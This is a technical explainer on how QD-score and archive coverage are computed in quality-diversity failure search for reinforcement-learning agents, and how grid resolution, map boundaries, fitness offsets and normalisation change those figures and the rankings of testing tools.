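# QD-score and archive coverage in failure search, and how they depend on the division into cells

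## How a failure archive is filled and scored

Quality-diversity (QD) search is a family of optimisation methods that return many solutions to one problem, each behaving differently and each the best of its kind that the search has found. Roboticists use it, for example, to collect many ways for a six-legged robot to walk. Testers of learned agents use the same methods to search for situations in which an agent does badly, which produces a map of failures. Two numbers usually summarise the map. The QD-score adds up the severity of the worst case stored in each region, and coverage is the share of regions that contain a case. Both depend on how the tester drew the regions, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

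### Why testers want varied failures

An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action until the task ends. Many agents learn their decision rule, or policy, by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Testers can't tell where a trained neural network will fail by inspecting it, so they run it in simulation from many starting conditions and look for the ones that make it fail.

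An ordinary optimiser would search for the single most damaging condition, but a developer who repairs only the worst crash may still have an agent that crashes in several unrelated ways. Simply counting failures has a different problem, because many of them can be near copies of one crash. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) object to that kind of counting in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that developers who want to improve an agent need to see the range of its wrong decisions, and that the spread of the faults also gives some idea of how thoroughly the tests exercised the network, which is otherwise hard to judge. Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, likewise treat automated failure discovery as exposing the distinct ways a system fails.

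### MAP-Elites on a simulated lander

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in detail MAP-Elites, the standard QD algorithm. Mazouni and colleagues applied it to Lunar Lander, a common reinforcement-learning exercise in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. They kept the terrain fixed and varied the initial force on the craft, which is given by a pair of numbers, each between −1000 and 1000. Each pair is one test case.

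Each run of the agent produces a descriptor and a fitness. The descriptor is the short list of numbers that places the test case on the map; here it was the craft's horizontal position and vertical velocity when it first touched the ground. The fitness, a term from evolutionary computing, is the number that the search maximises. In failure search it measures how badly the agent did, so a terrible crash has a high fitness. Mazouni and colleagues minimised the agent's total reward, which is equivalent to maximising its negative.

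The tester then divides the space of possible descriptors into cells, each of which holds at most one test case. This case is the cell's elite, the one with the highest fitness found there so far. The lander study used a regular 50 by 50 grid, but cells can also be irregular (Voronoi). The cells and their contents make up the archive.

The search begins with random starting conditions, which took 1,000 of the 5,000 runs in the lander study. After that it repeats a short loop until the budget runs out:

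1. Pick a filled cell at random and take the starting force stored in it.
2. Alter that force slightly.
3. Run the agent from the altered force.
4. Compute the descriptor and the fitness of the run.
5. Look up the cell for that descriptor. If the cell is empty, store the new case. If it holds a case with lower fitness, replace that case. Otherwise discard the new one.

Suppose a stored force pushes the craft gently to the left and it lands hard but safely. A slightly stronger push drives it into the ground further left and faster. The new case goes into the cell for that position and speed and competes only with any case already there, so a severe crash on the right of the pad cannot displace a milder one on the left. New cases often land near their parents on the map. In an experiment on evolving neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that most elites came from parents in the same region,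 although an elite's full ancestry often crossed large parts of the map. They took this as a reason to search all the cells at once, because a case from one region can lead to a better case in another.

Mazouni and colleagues also recorded a verdict for every run, counting it as a failure if the craft crashed or left the visible area. The verdict may not match the fitness, because an agent might collect very little reward without crashing. A tester avoids this mismatch by choosing a measure of severity that ranks every failure above every success.

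Failures that fill many cells vary in the descriptor, but not necessarily in other ways. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites and a related method filled far more cells with failures than random testing did, but the final states of those failures were up to 30 per cent closer together. Mazouni and colleagues' explanation is that the craft first touched down in many different places, which counted as different behaviours, and then often struck the same edge of the terrain.

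They also fixed all randomness in the simulator, so that a test case always gave the same result. Otherwise the storing rule is biased, because it keeps whatever scored highest on a single run. In *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*, Flageat, Lim and colleagues (2022) measured this bias in a search for good walking policies, where it favours lucky runs. They ran each stored policy 50 more times, averaged the results and filed the policies again by those averages. For MAP-Elites on a four-legged robot, coverage and QD-score each fell by up to 80 per cent. A failure search in a noisy simulator would favour the agent's unlucky runs in the same way.

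### Four numbers from one archive

Let the archive have n cells, and let fᵢ be the fitness of the elite in cell i, with fᵢ = 0 if the cell is empty. Let v be the number of cells in which the search has stored any test case, and c the number in which it has stored a case that makes the agent fail. Then:

- QD-score = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ
- Per-cell QD-score = QD-score ÷ n
- Visit coverage = v ÷ n
- Failure coverage = c ÷ n

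The sum makes sense only if no fitness falls below zero, since otherwise filling a cell could lower the score.

This worked example uses a lander archive of nine cells with invented severities from 0 to 10, where 5 or more means a crash.

| Speed at touchdown | Left of the pad | On the pad | Right of the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 1 | empty |
| Medium | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Fast | 9 | 8 | empty |

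The QD-score is 2 + 1 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 9 + 8 = 33, and the per-cell QD-score is 33 ÷ 9, or about 3.67. Seven of the nine cells hold a case, so visit coverage is 7/9, about 78 per cent. Three cells hold a crash (those with values 6, 9 and 8), so failure coverage is 3/9, about 33 per cent.

One more test could change these numbers in different ways. A safe landing of severity 2 in the empty slow cell on the right would raise the QD-score to 35 and visit coverage to 8/9, without changing failure coverage. A crash of severity 7 in the medium cell on the right would instead replace the 4 there, raising the QD-score to 36 and failure coverage to 4/9, without changing visit coverage. A second fast crash on the left, of severity 8, would change none of the three measures, because that cell already holds a 9. The archive is designed this way to keep similar failures from adding up in the total.

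Severity can be measured without a reward. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026), which studies robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions, uses the rate at which a policy fails in a given environment and sums the highest rate found in each occupied cell. In this report's terms, the sum is a QD-score with a fitness between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed the number of cells. The paper says the sum captures the archive's "adversarial coverage", a term readers could easily mistake for the share of cells filled.

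"Coverage" also has more than one definition. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, an introduction to the field, describe it as the percentage of cells filled. Flageat and colleagues define it as the number of filled cells. Their benchmark uses grids of 900 cells for some tasks and 10,000 for others, so a coverage of 900 is a full map in one task and 9 per cent of the map in another. Mouret and Clune divide the number of filled cells by the number that could possibly be filled. Some cells may be unreachable. For example, perhaps no starting force makes this agent touch down slowly to the right of the pad. Since nobody knows how many cells are reachable, they estimate the number by counting every cell that any run of any compared method has filled. Suppose another run had filled one of the two empty cells in the example and no run had filled the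 other. By their definition, this archive's coverage would be 7/8. If a later run then filled the last cell, the coverage would drop to 7/9, even though the archive itself had not changed.

The same search can also improve visit coverage and failure coverage by very different amounts. Mazouni and colleagues found that, on Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 14 per cent more cells than random testing but 189 per cent more cells with failures.

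### Where the measures came from

In their 2015 paper Mouret and Clune judged algorithms by four measures, all of which compare one run with the best results from every run of every method:

- Global performance is the highest fitness in the run divided by the highest fitness possible, or by the highest that anyone has found if the true maximum is unknown.
- Global reliability takes each cell that any run has filled, divides this run's fitness there by the best known fitness for that cell, and averages the ratios. A cell that this run left empty counts as zero.
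- Precision is the same average over only those cells that this run filled.
- Coverage is the number of cells this run filled divided by the number that any run filled.

By these definitions, global reliability equals precision multiplied by coverage. If the seven elites in the lander example average 0.8 of the best known severity in their cells, and other runs have filled one more cell, then precision is 0.8, coverage is 7/8 and global reliability is 0.7. Mouret and Clune considered global reliability the most important of the four measures for an algorithm meant to fill a map.

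A method can score better than another on one component and worse on a different one. When Mouret and Clune evolved the bodies of simulated soft robots, MAP-Elites beat two conventional evolutionary algorithms on reliability and coverage but lost to them on precision. The conventional algorithms had used their whole budget on a few cells and had done well in those. The paper was a preliminary draft and some of the runs had not finished, but one would expect the same pattern from any method that spreads a fixed budget over more cells.

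The QD-score arose from the difficulty of comparing MAP-Elites, which has a grid, with its main rival at the time, Novelty Search with Local Competition, which has none. The latter rewards a candidate for lying far from its neighbours in descriptor space and for outperforming them. Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) built a benchmark for comparing such methods in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, credit that paper with the new measure and give its formula under the name QD-score. They sorted the behaviours each method found into a common set of cells, took the highest fitness in each cell, counted empty cells as zero and added up the results.

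Their test bed was a robot in a maze. The descriptor recorded which of four directions the robot mostly faced during each fifth of its run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. In the easiest maze, a robot that reached the goal scored 1,000, so the maximum QD-score was 1,024,000. The cells used for scoring need not be the ones that guided the search. They used these 1,024 cells to score all fifteen variants in the study, including variants that had searched with a different descriptor, the robot's final position.

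The QD-score is similar to Mouret and Clune's global reliability, as Pugh, Soros and Stanley say, but it is a different quantity. *A Discretization-free Metric for Assessing Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Kent, Branke and colleagues, 2022) less accurately describes it as reliability under a new name. Global reliability divides the result in each cell by the best known result for that cell, so a cell where the agent can never do worse than severity 2 carries as much weight as one where it can reach 10. The QD-score is a plain sum, so the first cell can contribute at most 2 and the second up to 10. The plain sum may be the more sensible choice for a tester who cares about harm.

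Kent and colleagues noted in 2022 that recent papers mostly reported QD-score and coverage. Researchers still report both; for example, *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives QD-score curves for 18 tasks and maps of archive coverage.

### Different archives with the same score

A map can have full coverage and still score poorly, so coverage alone is not enough to judge a run. In the easiest maze, most of the MAP-Elites runs that searched by direction scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but Pugh, Soros and Stanley report three runs that scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 with every cell filled. Many of the cells in those three runs held robots that had driven around inside a dead end.

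The QD-score reflects that defect, but it sums the severities without showing how they are distributed, so many mild failures and a few severe ones can give the same total. The four nine-cell archives below all have a QD-score of 33 and a per-cell QD-score of 3.67. As before, a severity of 5 or more counts as a crash.

| Severities stored | Visit coverage | Failure coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 (the example above) | 7/9 | 3/9 |
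| 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 6/9 | 6/9 |
| 10, 10, 10, 3 | 4/9 | 3/9 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 9/9 | 0/9 |

The second archive describes an agent that crashes mildly in six kinds of landing, and the third an agent that crashes as badly as possible in three. The fourth archive contains no crashes, yet it has the best visit coverage of the four. AIhub's *Benchmarking quality-diversity algorithms on neuroevolution for reinforcement learning* (2022) similarly notes that, in searches for good agents, a large and varied population of poor agents can match a small population of good ones.

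Flageat and colleagues recommend plotting the archive profile, which shows how many cells hold an elite at or above each fitness threshold. In the worked example, seven cells reach severity 1, six reach 2, and the counts continue 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 up to severity 10. These counts add up to the QD-score of 33 because an elite of severity 6, for example, is counted six times. Flageat and colleagues prove that, in general, the area under the profile is proportional to the QD-score. Failure coverage is the height of the profile at the crash threshold divided by the number of cells. The fourth archive's profile starts at nine cells, falls to six at severity 4 and is zero from severity 5 upwards, which shows that its score of 33 includes no crashes.

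## What cell size and map boundaries do to the numbers

A tester can change all four numbers without rerunning the agent by sorting the same test cases into different cells (re-binning). The lander archive had nine cells, for three speeds and three positions. A tester who does not care where the craft touched down could merge the positions and keep one cell for each speed. The slow cell would then hold the 2, the medium cell the 6 and the fast cell the 9. The QD-score would drop from 33 to 17, while visit coverage would rise from 78 to 100 per cent. Every row below describes the same agent and landings.

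| Cells | QD-score | Per-cell QD-score | Visit coverage | Failure coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and position | 33 | 3.67 | 7/9 | 3/9 |
| Position only | 21 | 7.00 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Speed only | 17 | 5.67 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| One cell | 9 | 9.00 | 1/1 | 1/1 |

### Splitting every cell

Suppose a tester splits every cell into k equal pieces and sorts all the test cases again. Take one filled cell whose worst case has severity s. That case now lies in one of the k pieces and still contributes s. Each of the other pieces is either empty, and adds nothing, or holds a case with a severity between 0 and s. The original cell therefore contributes at least s and at most k × s. Adding up the whole map gives:

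- QD-score before ≤ QD-score after ≤ k × QD-score before

A filled cell becomes between one and k filled pieces, and an empty cell becomes k empty ones. Since the total number of cells grows exactly k-fold:

- coverage before ÷ k ≤ coverage after ≤ coverage before

When each cell is split into k smaller cells, visit coverage can only fall or stay the same, and the QD-score can only rise or stay the same. Failure coverage also can only fall or stay the same, provided that the fitness ranks every failure above every success. The same is true of the per-cell QD-score, because its numerator grows at most k-fold while its denominator grows exactly k-fold.

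These inequalities depend on some conditions. If severities can be negative, a newly separated case may lower the QD-score. If the tester splits only some of the cells, coverage can rise: splitting the filled cell of a half-filled two-cell map may give two filled cells out of three. The new cells must also fit inside the old ones. The cells of a 20 by 20 grid fit inside those of a 10 by 10 grid, but the cells of a 15 by 15 grid do not, so the QD-score can fall or coverage can rise. On a line from 0 to 1, failures at 0.45 and 0.55 occupy both cells of a two-cell map but share the middle cell of a three-cell map, which lowers the QD-score. Failures at 0.2 and 0.4 share one cell of the two-cell map but occupy two cells of the three-cell map, which raises coverage from 50 to 67 per cent.

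The tester also needs a record of every test case, because an archive keeps only the elites. The elites are enough to recompute the scores when cells are merged, since the worst case in a merged cell is the worst of the elites that went into it. But if each cell is split into k pieces, each stored elite goes into one piece and the other pieces look empty, even if the search found failures there and discarded them. The QD-score then stays the same and coverage falls to exactly 1/k of its earlier value, whatever the agent did.

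Norstein, Ellefsen and Glette avoided this problem in *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023). They evolved pairs of terrains and simulated creatures that walk across them, using an archive of 25 by 25 cells to guide the search. They logged all the pairs they found, including those the archive had rejected, on a separate 100 by 100 map. The archive's 625 elites alone could have filled at most 6.25 per cent of that map.

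The QD-score measures different things at the two extremes of cell size. With a single cell, coverage is 100 per cent as soon as the search has stored anything, and the QD-score is the severity of the worst failure, which is what an ordinary optimiser maximises. With cells so small that only failures with identical descriptors share one, the QD-score is the sum of the severities of all failures with distinct descriptors, so near copies of one crash each add to it. Dividing the map further leaves the QD-score unchanged, while coverage keeps falling towards zero.

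A useful grid lies somewhere in between, but the mathematics does not determine where. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe the resolution as a tolerance that decides when two descriptors count as different. Mouret and Clune let the user's preference or the available computing power set the resolution. The tolerance is a judgement about how much the agent's behaviour must differ for two crashes to count as different, and the computing budget has no bearing on that.

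Some methods re-bin while the search is running. Mouret and Clune's version of MAP-Elites starts with large cells and subdivides them after set numbers of evaluations. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) describes MAP-Elites with sliding boundaries, which periodically redraws the borders to follow the solutions found and increases the resolution over time. In one version of their search, Norstein and colleagues used a descriptor that estimated a terrain's novelty by how badly a neural network reproduced it. They retrained the network every 100 iterations. After each retraining, some pairs from separate cells landed in the same cell, and coverage dropped slightly. Such a drop does not mean that the search has got worse.

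### Two tools that change places

Changing the grid can affect comparisons between tools because it can change their numbers in different proportions. Suppose two tools test the same agent and measure severity from 0 to 1. Tool A finds nine failures of severity 0.6, one at the centre of each of the nine cells in the lower-left quarter of a 6 by 6 grid. Tool B finds four failures of severity 0.9, one at the centre of each quarter of the map. Every stored case is a failure, so visit coverage and failure coverage are equal.

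| Grid | Coverage, A | Coverage, B | QD-score, A | QD-score, B | Per-cell, A | Per-cell, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 by 2 | 25% | 100% | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 3 by 3 | 44% | 44% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 6 by 6 | 25% | 11% | 5.4 | 3.6 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 18 by 18 | 2.8% | 1.2% | 5.4 | 3.6 | 0.017 | 0.011 |

On the 2 by 2 grid Tool B is ahead on all three measures. On the 6 by 6 grid Tool A is ahead on all three, and it stays ahead on finer grids. (Tool A's coverage can rise between the 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 grids because the cells of one do not fit inside those of the other.)

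Either ranking can be reasonable. A developer who expects all the failures in one quarter of the map to share a cause would prefer Tool B, which found more severe failures and found them in every quarter. A developer who would have to repair the nine failures separately might prefer Tool A. The choice of grid determines which tool ranks higher, and it is often made before anyone has seen a failure.

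Dividing the QD-score by the number of cells does not prevent the reversal, although researchers use the per-cell score for this purpose. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, normalise the QD-score by the archive size to make it invariant to resolution. The division does remove the most basic effect, that an archive with more cells has more terms to add up. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) includes a benchmark with a 10,000-cell archive in which every solution has a fitness of 1. The QD-score is therefore exactly 10,000 times the coverage, and the per-cell score would equal the coverage.

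The per-cell score is roughly stable across grids when the search has filled nearly every cell with a case close to the worst possible there. The score then approximates the average worst-case severity over the map, which depends little on how finely the tester divides it. A set of nine failures, or of a few thousand on a fine grid, is far from meeting that condition.

Moving the borders can matter as much as changing the number of cells. Geographers see both effects in census data, where averages change with the size of the districts and where their borders run. Suppose the map still has nine cells, but the two inner borders on each axis are at one sixth and one third of its length, between Tool A's rows and columns of failures. Tool A now has 100 per cent coverage and a QD-score of 5.4, while Tool B has 44 per cent and 3.6. On the evenly spaced 3 by 3 grid, they tied on coverage and Tool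 B had the higher QD-score. Cells fitted to one tool's failures are therefore a poor basis for scoring another tool.

### How many cells a test budget can fill

If each test case can occupy only one cell, N tests fill at most N cells. Coverage of a map with M cells therefore cannot exceed N/M, however good the search is.

How close to that ceiling a search comes depends on where its tests land. The simplest assumption is that each descriptor is equally likely to fall in any cell, independently of the others. One test then misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/M, and all N tests miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)ᴺ. The expected coverage is the chance that at least one test hits the cell:

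- expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/M)ᴺ

The table applies this to 5,000 tests, the budget of the lander study. The last column shows the result if the tests are spread evenly over one tenth of the map instead of the whole map.

| Cells | Ceiling | Expected, spread over the whole map | Expected, confined to a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | about 100% | 10% |
| 2,500 | 100% | 86% | 10% |
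| 10,000 | 50% | 39% | 9.9% |
| 250,000 | 2% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Coverage differs clearly between the scattered and confined tests on the map with 2,500 cells, but hardly at all on the map with 250,000 cells. There, nearly every test has a cell to itself in both cases, so coverage mostly reflects how many tests the tester ran.

By the same formula, using more cells can raise the QD-score even if the agent doesn't change. If all 5,000 tests produce failures of severity 0.6, spread evenly over the map, the expected QD-score is 60 with 100 cells and about 2,970 with 250,000. The score per cell, however, falls from 0.6 to about 0.012.

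Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, point out that the number of cells in a regular grid grows exponentially with the number of descriptor dimensions. With ten divisions per dimension, two dimensions give 100 cells, four give 10,000 and six give a million. With six dimensions, 5,000 tests could cover at most 0.5 per cent of the cells.

Real descriptors are rarely uniform, and for independent tests any unevenness lowers the expected coverage, because repeated hits on the likelier cells leave others empty. Fontaine and Nikolaidis use a benchmark designed to have uneven descriptors. Each solution is a list of 100 numbers, and its descriptor is a pair of sums, one for each half of the list. Sums of many random numbers cluster near the middle of their range, so if each number is drawn uniformly from its permitted interval, about nine tenths of the solutions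 fall in the central 3 per cent of the map. On one version of this benchmark, MAP-Elites covered only 50.8 per cent of 10,000 cells after at least 360,000 evaluations. The same number of evaluations would have left practically no cell empty if they had landed uniformly.

The formula is therefore a baseline for independent tests spread uniformly at random over the cells, and does not predict what a particular search will achieve. The tests in MAP-Elites are not independent, because each new case starts from a stored one and often lands near it. A search that aimed at empty cells could exceed the baseline, but its coverage could never exceed N/M.

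### Where the map ends

A grid needs a lowest and a highest value for each descriptor. Some descriptors, such as a percentage of time, have natural limits, but for others, such as the speed of a crash, the tester has to choose them. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues mention that dividing the space into a grid is difficult when the bounds are highly irregular.

Widening the map's boundaries may add only empty cells. Suppose the tester doubles both axes of the map used for Tools A and B, extending it upwards and to the right, and keeps the cell size of the 6 by 6 grid. The map now has 144 cells instead of 36. If the added cells are all empty, the QD-scores remain 5.4 and 3.6, but coverage falls from 25 to 6.3 per cent for Tool A and from 11 to 2.8 per cent for Tool B.

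If the tester instead keeps 36 cells and stretches them to fit the larger box, some of Tool A's failures fall into the same cells. Both tools then fill four cells, or 11 per cent, and the QD-scores are 2.4 for Tool A and 3.6 for Tool B. The wider box has reversed the order of the QD-scores, although both maps are 6 by 6 grids. Readers therefore can't interpret a study's scores from the number of cells alone.

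Rescaling a descriptor has the same effect as moving the map's limits. Norstein and colleagues multiplied each terrain's average steepness by 50 before mapping it, because terrains with very high average steepness are difficult to create. They sensibly chose the constant so that the map would hold reasonable terrains, but another constant would have given the same terrains a different coverage.

Some cases will still fall outside the box. Software can discard them, which removes those failures from every score, or move them to the nearest cell inside. *GridArchive* (Marrero, 2024), Python code for grid archives, moves them by calculating a cell index from the descriptor and clipping it to the first or last cell on each axis.

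A lander map might have 50 columns for positions from −1 to 1. Landings at 1.3 and 1.9 would belong in columns 58 and 73, which do not exist, so both are clipped into column 50 with a landing at 0.99. If their speeds also match, the archive keeps only the worst of the three. An edge cell therefore covers everything beyond the border as well as its own narrow strip. In failure search this can badly distort the map, because a craft that lands far outside the expected range may also have crashed unusually hard. The map would then show a rim of severe failures produced partly by clipping. A tester can check for this by counting how many descriptors fell outside the limits.

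### Cells that no test can reach

Coverage counts an unreachable cell the same way as a reachable one that the search missed. A tester can tell the two apart exactly only where someone can work out which cells are reachable, as in a standard benchmark with a simulated robot arm.

The arm moves in a plane and has n links, each of length 1. The descriptor is the position of its tip, and the map is a square from −n to n on both axes. The tip can reach any point within distance n of the base and nothing beyond, so the corners of the square are out of reach. The reachable disc has area πn² and the square has area 4n², so the disc covers π/4 of the map, or about 78.5 per cent.

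*Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021), an earlier paper by Fontaine and Nikolaidis, gives this figure as the maximum coverage. The limit on an actual grid is slightly higher, because a cell on the edge of the disc counts as filled if the tip reaches any part of it. In their later paper, they checked which cells of a 100 by 100 grid overlap the disc and found 8,024, or 80.24 per cent. The same count gives a maximum of 88 per cent on a 10 by 10 grid and 79.5 per cent on a 200 by 200 grid, so even a perfect search would have lower coverage on a finer grid.

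The ceiling affects how the published results compare. CMA-MAE, the algorithm that Fontaine and Nikolaidis proposed, reached an average coverage of 79.24 per cent on the 100 by 100 grid. This is almost 99 per cent of what can be filled, even though about a fifth of the map stayed empty. MAP-Elites reached 74.09 per cent. The difference in coverage is only about five percentage points, but MAP-Elites missed about 615 reachable cells, while CMA-MAE missed about 100.

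Most problems have no such formula, and the ceiling may vary from case to case. *Optimisation and Illumination of a Real-world Workforce Scheduling and Routing Application* (2018) applied MAP-Elites to planning the work and travel of staff, and coverage was often above 70 per cent. According to the paper, some cells may be impossible to fill because a particular planning problem has no feasible solution there. Coverage of 70 per cent could therefore be close to the ceiling for one problem and well below it for another.

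This difficulty is greater in agent testing when the descriptor comes from the agent's own behaviour. An agent that always brakes early may never touch down fast, whatever the starting force, so a search can't fill the fast cells for that agent, though it could for a more reckless one. Two agents tested on the same grid can therefore have different maximum visit coverage, and a lower value for the cautious agent doesn't necessarily mean that the search explored it less thoroughly.

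The maximum failure coverage can be lower still, because the agent may behave safely throughout some cells that the search can reach. Norstein and colleagues found the opposite case when they searched for good walkers. In one corner of their fine map, every pair of creature and terrain they found had a fitness of zero. Terrains in that corner needed a high maximum height but a low average steepness, which is possible only with a tall wall right after the starting area, and no creature could get past it. Such cells count toward visit coverage but add nothing to the QD-score.

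### Letting one case fill several cells

So far each test case has belonged to exactly one cell, but in some archives it can belong to several. Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation*, evolved synthetic sounds and sorted them with a trained classifier, which gives every sound a confidence score for each of 521 classes. Each class is a cell, and the confidence score is the sound's fitness in that cell.

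In Jónsson and colleagues' experiment, a new sound by default takes every cell that is empty or whose current elite it beats, so the first sound fills the whole map and coverage is 100 per cent from the start. They repeated the experiment with each sound allowed to win only the cell for which the classifier gave it the highest confidence. Coverage then reached 57.4 per cent, plus or minus 3.4 points, which is about 300 of the 521 classes.

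The QD-score of the restricted runs followed a similar path to that of a set of runs with a simpler sound generator, although coverage was 57 per cent in the restricted runs and 100 per cent throughout in the others. The rule also affected which sounds the search could build on, so the drop in coverage does not come from re-sorting a fixed collection. The starting value of 100 per cent, however, follows from the rule alone.

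A failure search would face the same choice if it sorted crashes by type with a classifier that gives each crash a score for every type. Under the permissive rule, one crash could fill the entire map, so coverage would not measure the variety of crashes. Counting the distinct test cases in the archive would reveal this.

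## Fitness offsets and normalization

The examples so far have had no negative fitness values, but many objectives produce them. Suppose an archive holds elites of fitness 6 and 4, for a QD-score of 10. If the search then stores a case of fitness −3 in an empty cell, the score drops to 7, although the archive still holds both earlier elites. If every elite has negative fitness, the archive scores lower than an empty one.

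Negative objectives are common enough to appear in tutorials. The introductory example for pyribs, a Python library for QD search, maximises the negative of the sum of the squares of ten numbers, which is never above zero. Without a correction, the best possible QD-score for that problem is 0, which is also the score of an empty archive.

Raw sums can also rank a worse archive above a better one. Suppose one search on that problem fills four cells with solutions of fitness −20, and another fills eight cells with solutions of fitness −15. The second search fills twice as many cells and finds better solutions, but its score is −120, lower than the first search's −80.

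### How an offset changes the ranking

The usual remedy is to subtract a constant c, the offset, from every fitness value, with c low enough that no stored solution falls below it. If the archive has n filled cells and its fitness values add up to S, then:

- QD-score with offset = S − n × c

A negative offset adds a fixed bonus for every filled cell, and the size of that bonus can decide which of two archives scores higher. Suppose archive A has 10 filled cells with a mean fitness of 9, and archive B has 20 filled cells with a mean fitness of 4.

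| Offset | Archive A | Archive B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 |
| −1 | 100 | 100 |
| −5 | 140 | 180 |
| −100 | 1,090 | 2,080 |

A leads with no offset, the two tie at an offset of −1, and B leads at every lower offset. In general, two archives with different numbers of filled cells tie when c equals the difference between their raw sums divided by the difference between their filled-cell counts, which here is (90 − 80) ÷ (10 − 20) = −1.

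At an offset of −100, B's score is nearly twice A's because B has twice as many filled cells. As the offset decreases further, the ratio of the scores approaches the ratio of the cell counts, and the ranking depends only on coverage. For example, if severities run from 0 to 10, an archive with 20 filled cells scores higher than one with 19 at any offset below −190, even if the 20 cases are all harmless and the 19 are all as severe as possible.

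An offset can also separate archives that would otherwise tie. The four nine-cell lander archives in the first section all scored 33, with 7, 6, 4 and 9 filled cells. With an offset of −1 they score 40, 39, 37 and 42, so the archive without any crashes ranks first. With an offset of 1 they score 26, 27, 29 and 24, and the same archive ranks last. Both offsets are allowed because no stored severity is below 1.

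One way to choose an offset c is to decide what fitness an empty cell should count as. On a fixed grid, ranking archives by S − n × c gives the same order as filling every empty cell with an imaginary solution of fitness c and summing over all cells. The two totals differ only by c times the number of cells in the grid, which is the same for every archive. An offset of −100 therefore treats each empty cell as if it held a solution of fitness −100, which is a heavy penalty if real solutions never score below zero.

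The offset does not change which cases plain MAP-Elites stores. The algorithm only checks which of two fitness values in the same cell is higher, and subtracting a constant from both does not change that. A reader can undo the offset if a study reports it along with the number of filled cells. For example, Archive B's QD-score of 180 at an offset of −5, with 20 filled cells, becomes 180 − 20 × 5 = 80.

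### What the software does

In the pyribs GitHub thread *Adjustments to use negative objectives (cost)*, the maintainers talked with a user who wanted to minimise a cost and had considered maximising its negative. The normalised QD-score would then start at 0, drop to a large negative number and rise slowly back towards zero, which makes the progress curve confusing.

The maintainers pointed to a newly added offset setting. When the user asked whether unexplored cells would now receive the offset instead of zero, the maintainers replied that the QD-score leaves those cells out entirely. They confirmed that the score cannot fall during a run as long as no solution is below the offset. A solution exactly at the offset adds nothing to the score.

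The harder problem was how to choose the offset, since the user's cost had no theoretical upper limit. The user rejected two alternatives:

- Using the worst cost found so far would let a single terrible solution inflate the score of every other one.
- Maximising 1 ÷ cost would keep everything positive but stretch the scale. Reducing a cost from 2 to 1 would add 0.5, for example, while reducing it from 10 to 5 would add only 0.1.

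The user thought an empirical limit might work. The maintainers had no general answer for objectives with unknown limits, and one suggested that working it out "may be a small paper in itself".

QDax, another widely used library, has the opposite sign convention. Its code sums the fitness of the filled cells and adds the offset once per filled cell. According to the documentation, the offset is meant to make the score positive and increasing with the number of individuals. For an objective that can go as low as −300, a pyribs user would enter −300 and a QDax user would enter 300. Using the QDax value in pyribs would subtract 300 from every elite's fitness. For 20 elites with a mean fitness of −100, the score would be −8,000 instead of 4,000.

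The introductory example for QDax sets the offset to 0. This is a reasonable starting value, but a tester who copies the example into a task with negative fitness will get the sum of the raw fitness values. Readers therefore cannot reconstruct a paper's scores if it names its library but omits the offset.

### When the number of solutions dominates

Even with a sensible offset, the QD-score can be a poor measure of quality. With an offset of zero, the score is the number of filled cells multiplied by their mean fitness. If methods differ far more in the number of cells they fill than in mean fitness, the score mostly reflects the number of filled cells.

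Huber, Helenon and colleagues (2023) found this in *Quality Diversity under Sparse Interaction and Sparse Reward*, which compared 15 search methods on robot grasping. The ten tasks paired each of two arm and gripper combinations with each of five household objects. The descriptor was the gripper's position when it first touched the object. The fitness rewarded low energy use and steady contact, and was 0 if the robot failed to pick the object up.

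At best, about 0.06 per cent of random movements produced a successful grasp. The methods differed greatly in how many successful grasps they found, and the QD-score mainly reflected that number. Huber and colleagues concluded that the QD-score duplicated the coverage of successful grasps, which they already reported. They therefore added the fitness of each method's ten best grasps as a separate measure of quality.

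The extra measure separated the methods. In the longer runs (400,000 evaluations), the versions of MAP-Elites that preferred any successful grasp as a parent covered the most cells, while those that preferred the fittest parents covered fewer but found slightly better top grasps. A failure search for a reliable agent could behave similarly, because most tests would produce no failure and the tools might differ mainly in how many failures they found.

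### Scaling by known limits

Researchers often rescale fitness to a standard range as well as shifting it. If the lowest possible fitness is a and the highest is b, the rescaled value is (f − a) ÷ (b − a), which lies between 0 and 1. Adding this up over the n filled cells gives:

- normalised QD-score = (S − n × a) ÷ (b − a)

The numerator is the QD-score with an offset of a. The denominator is the same for every archive in the comparison, so any change in the ranking comes from the choice of a.

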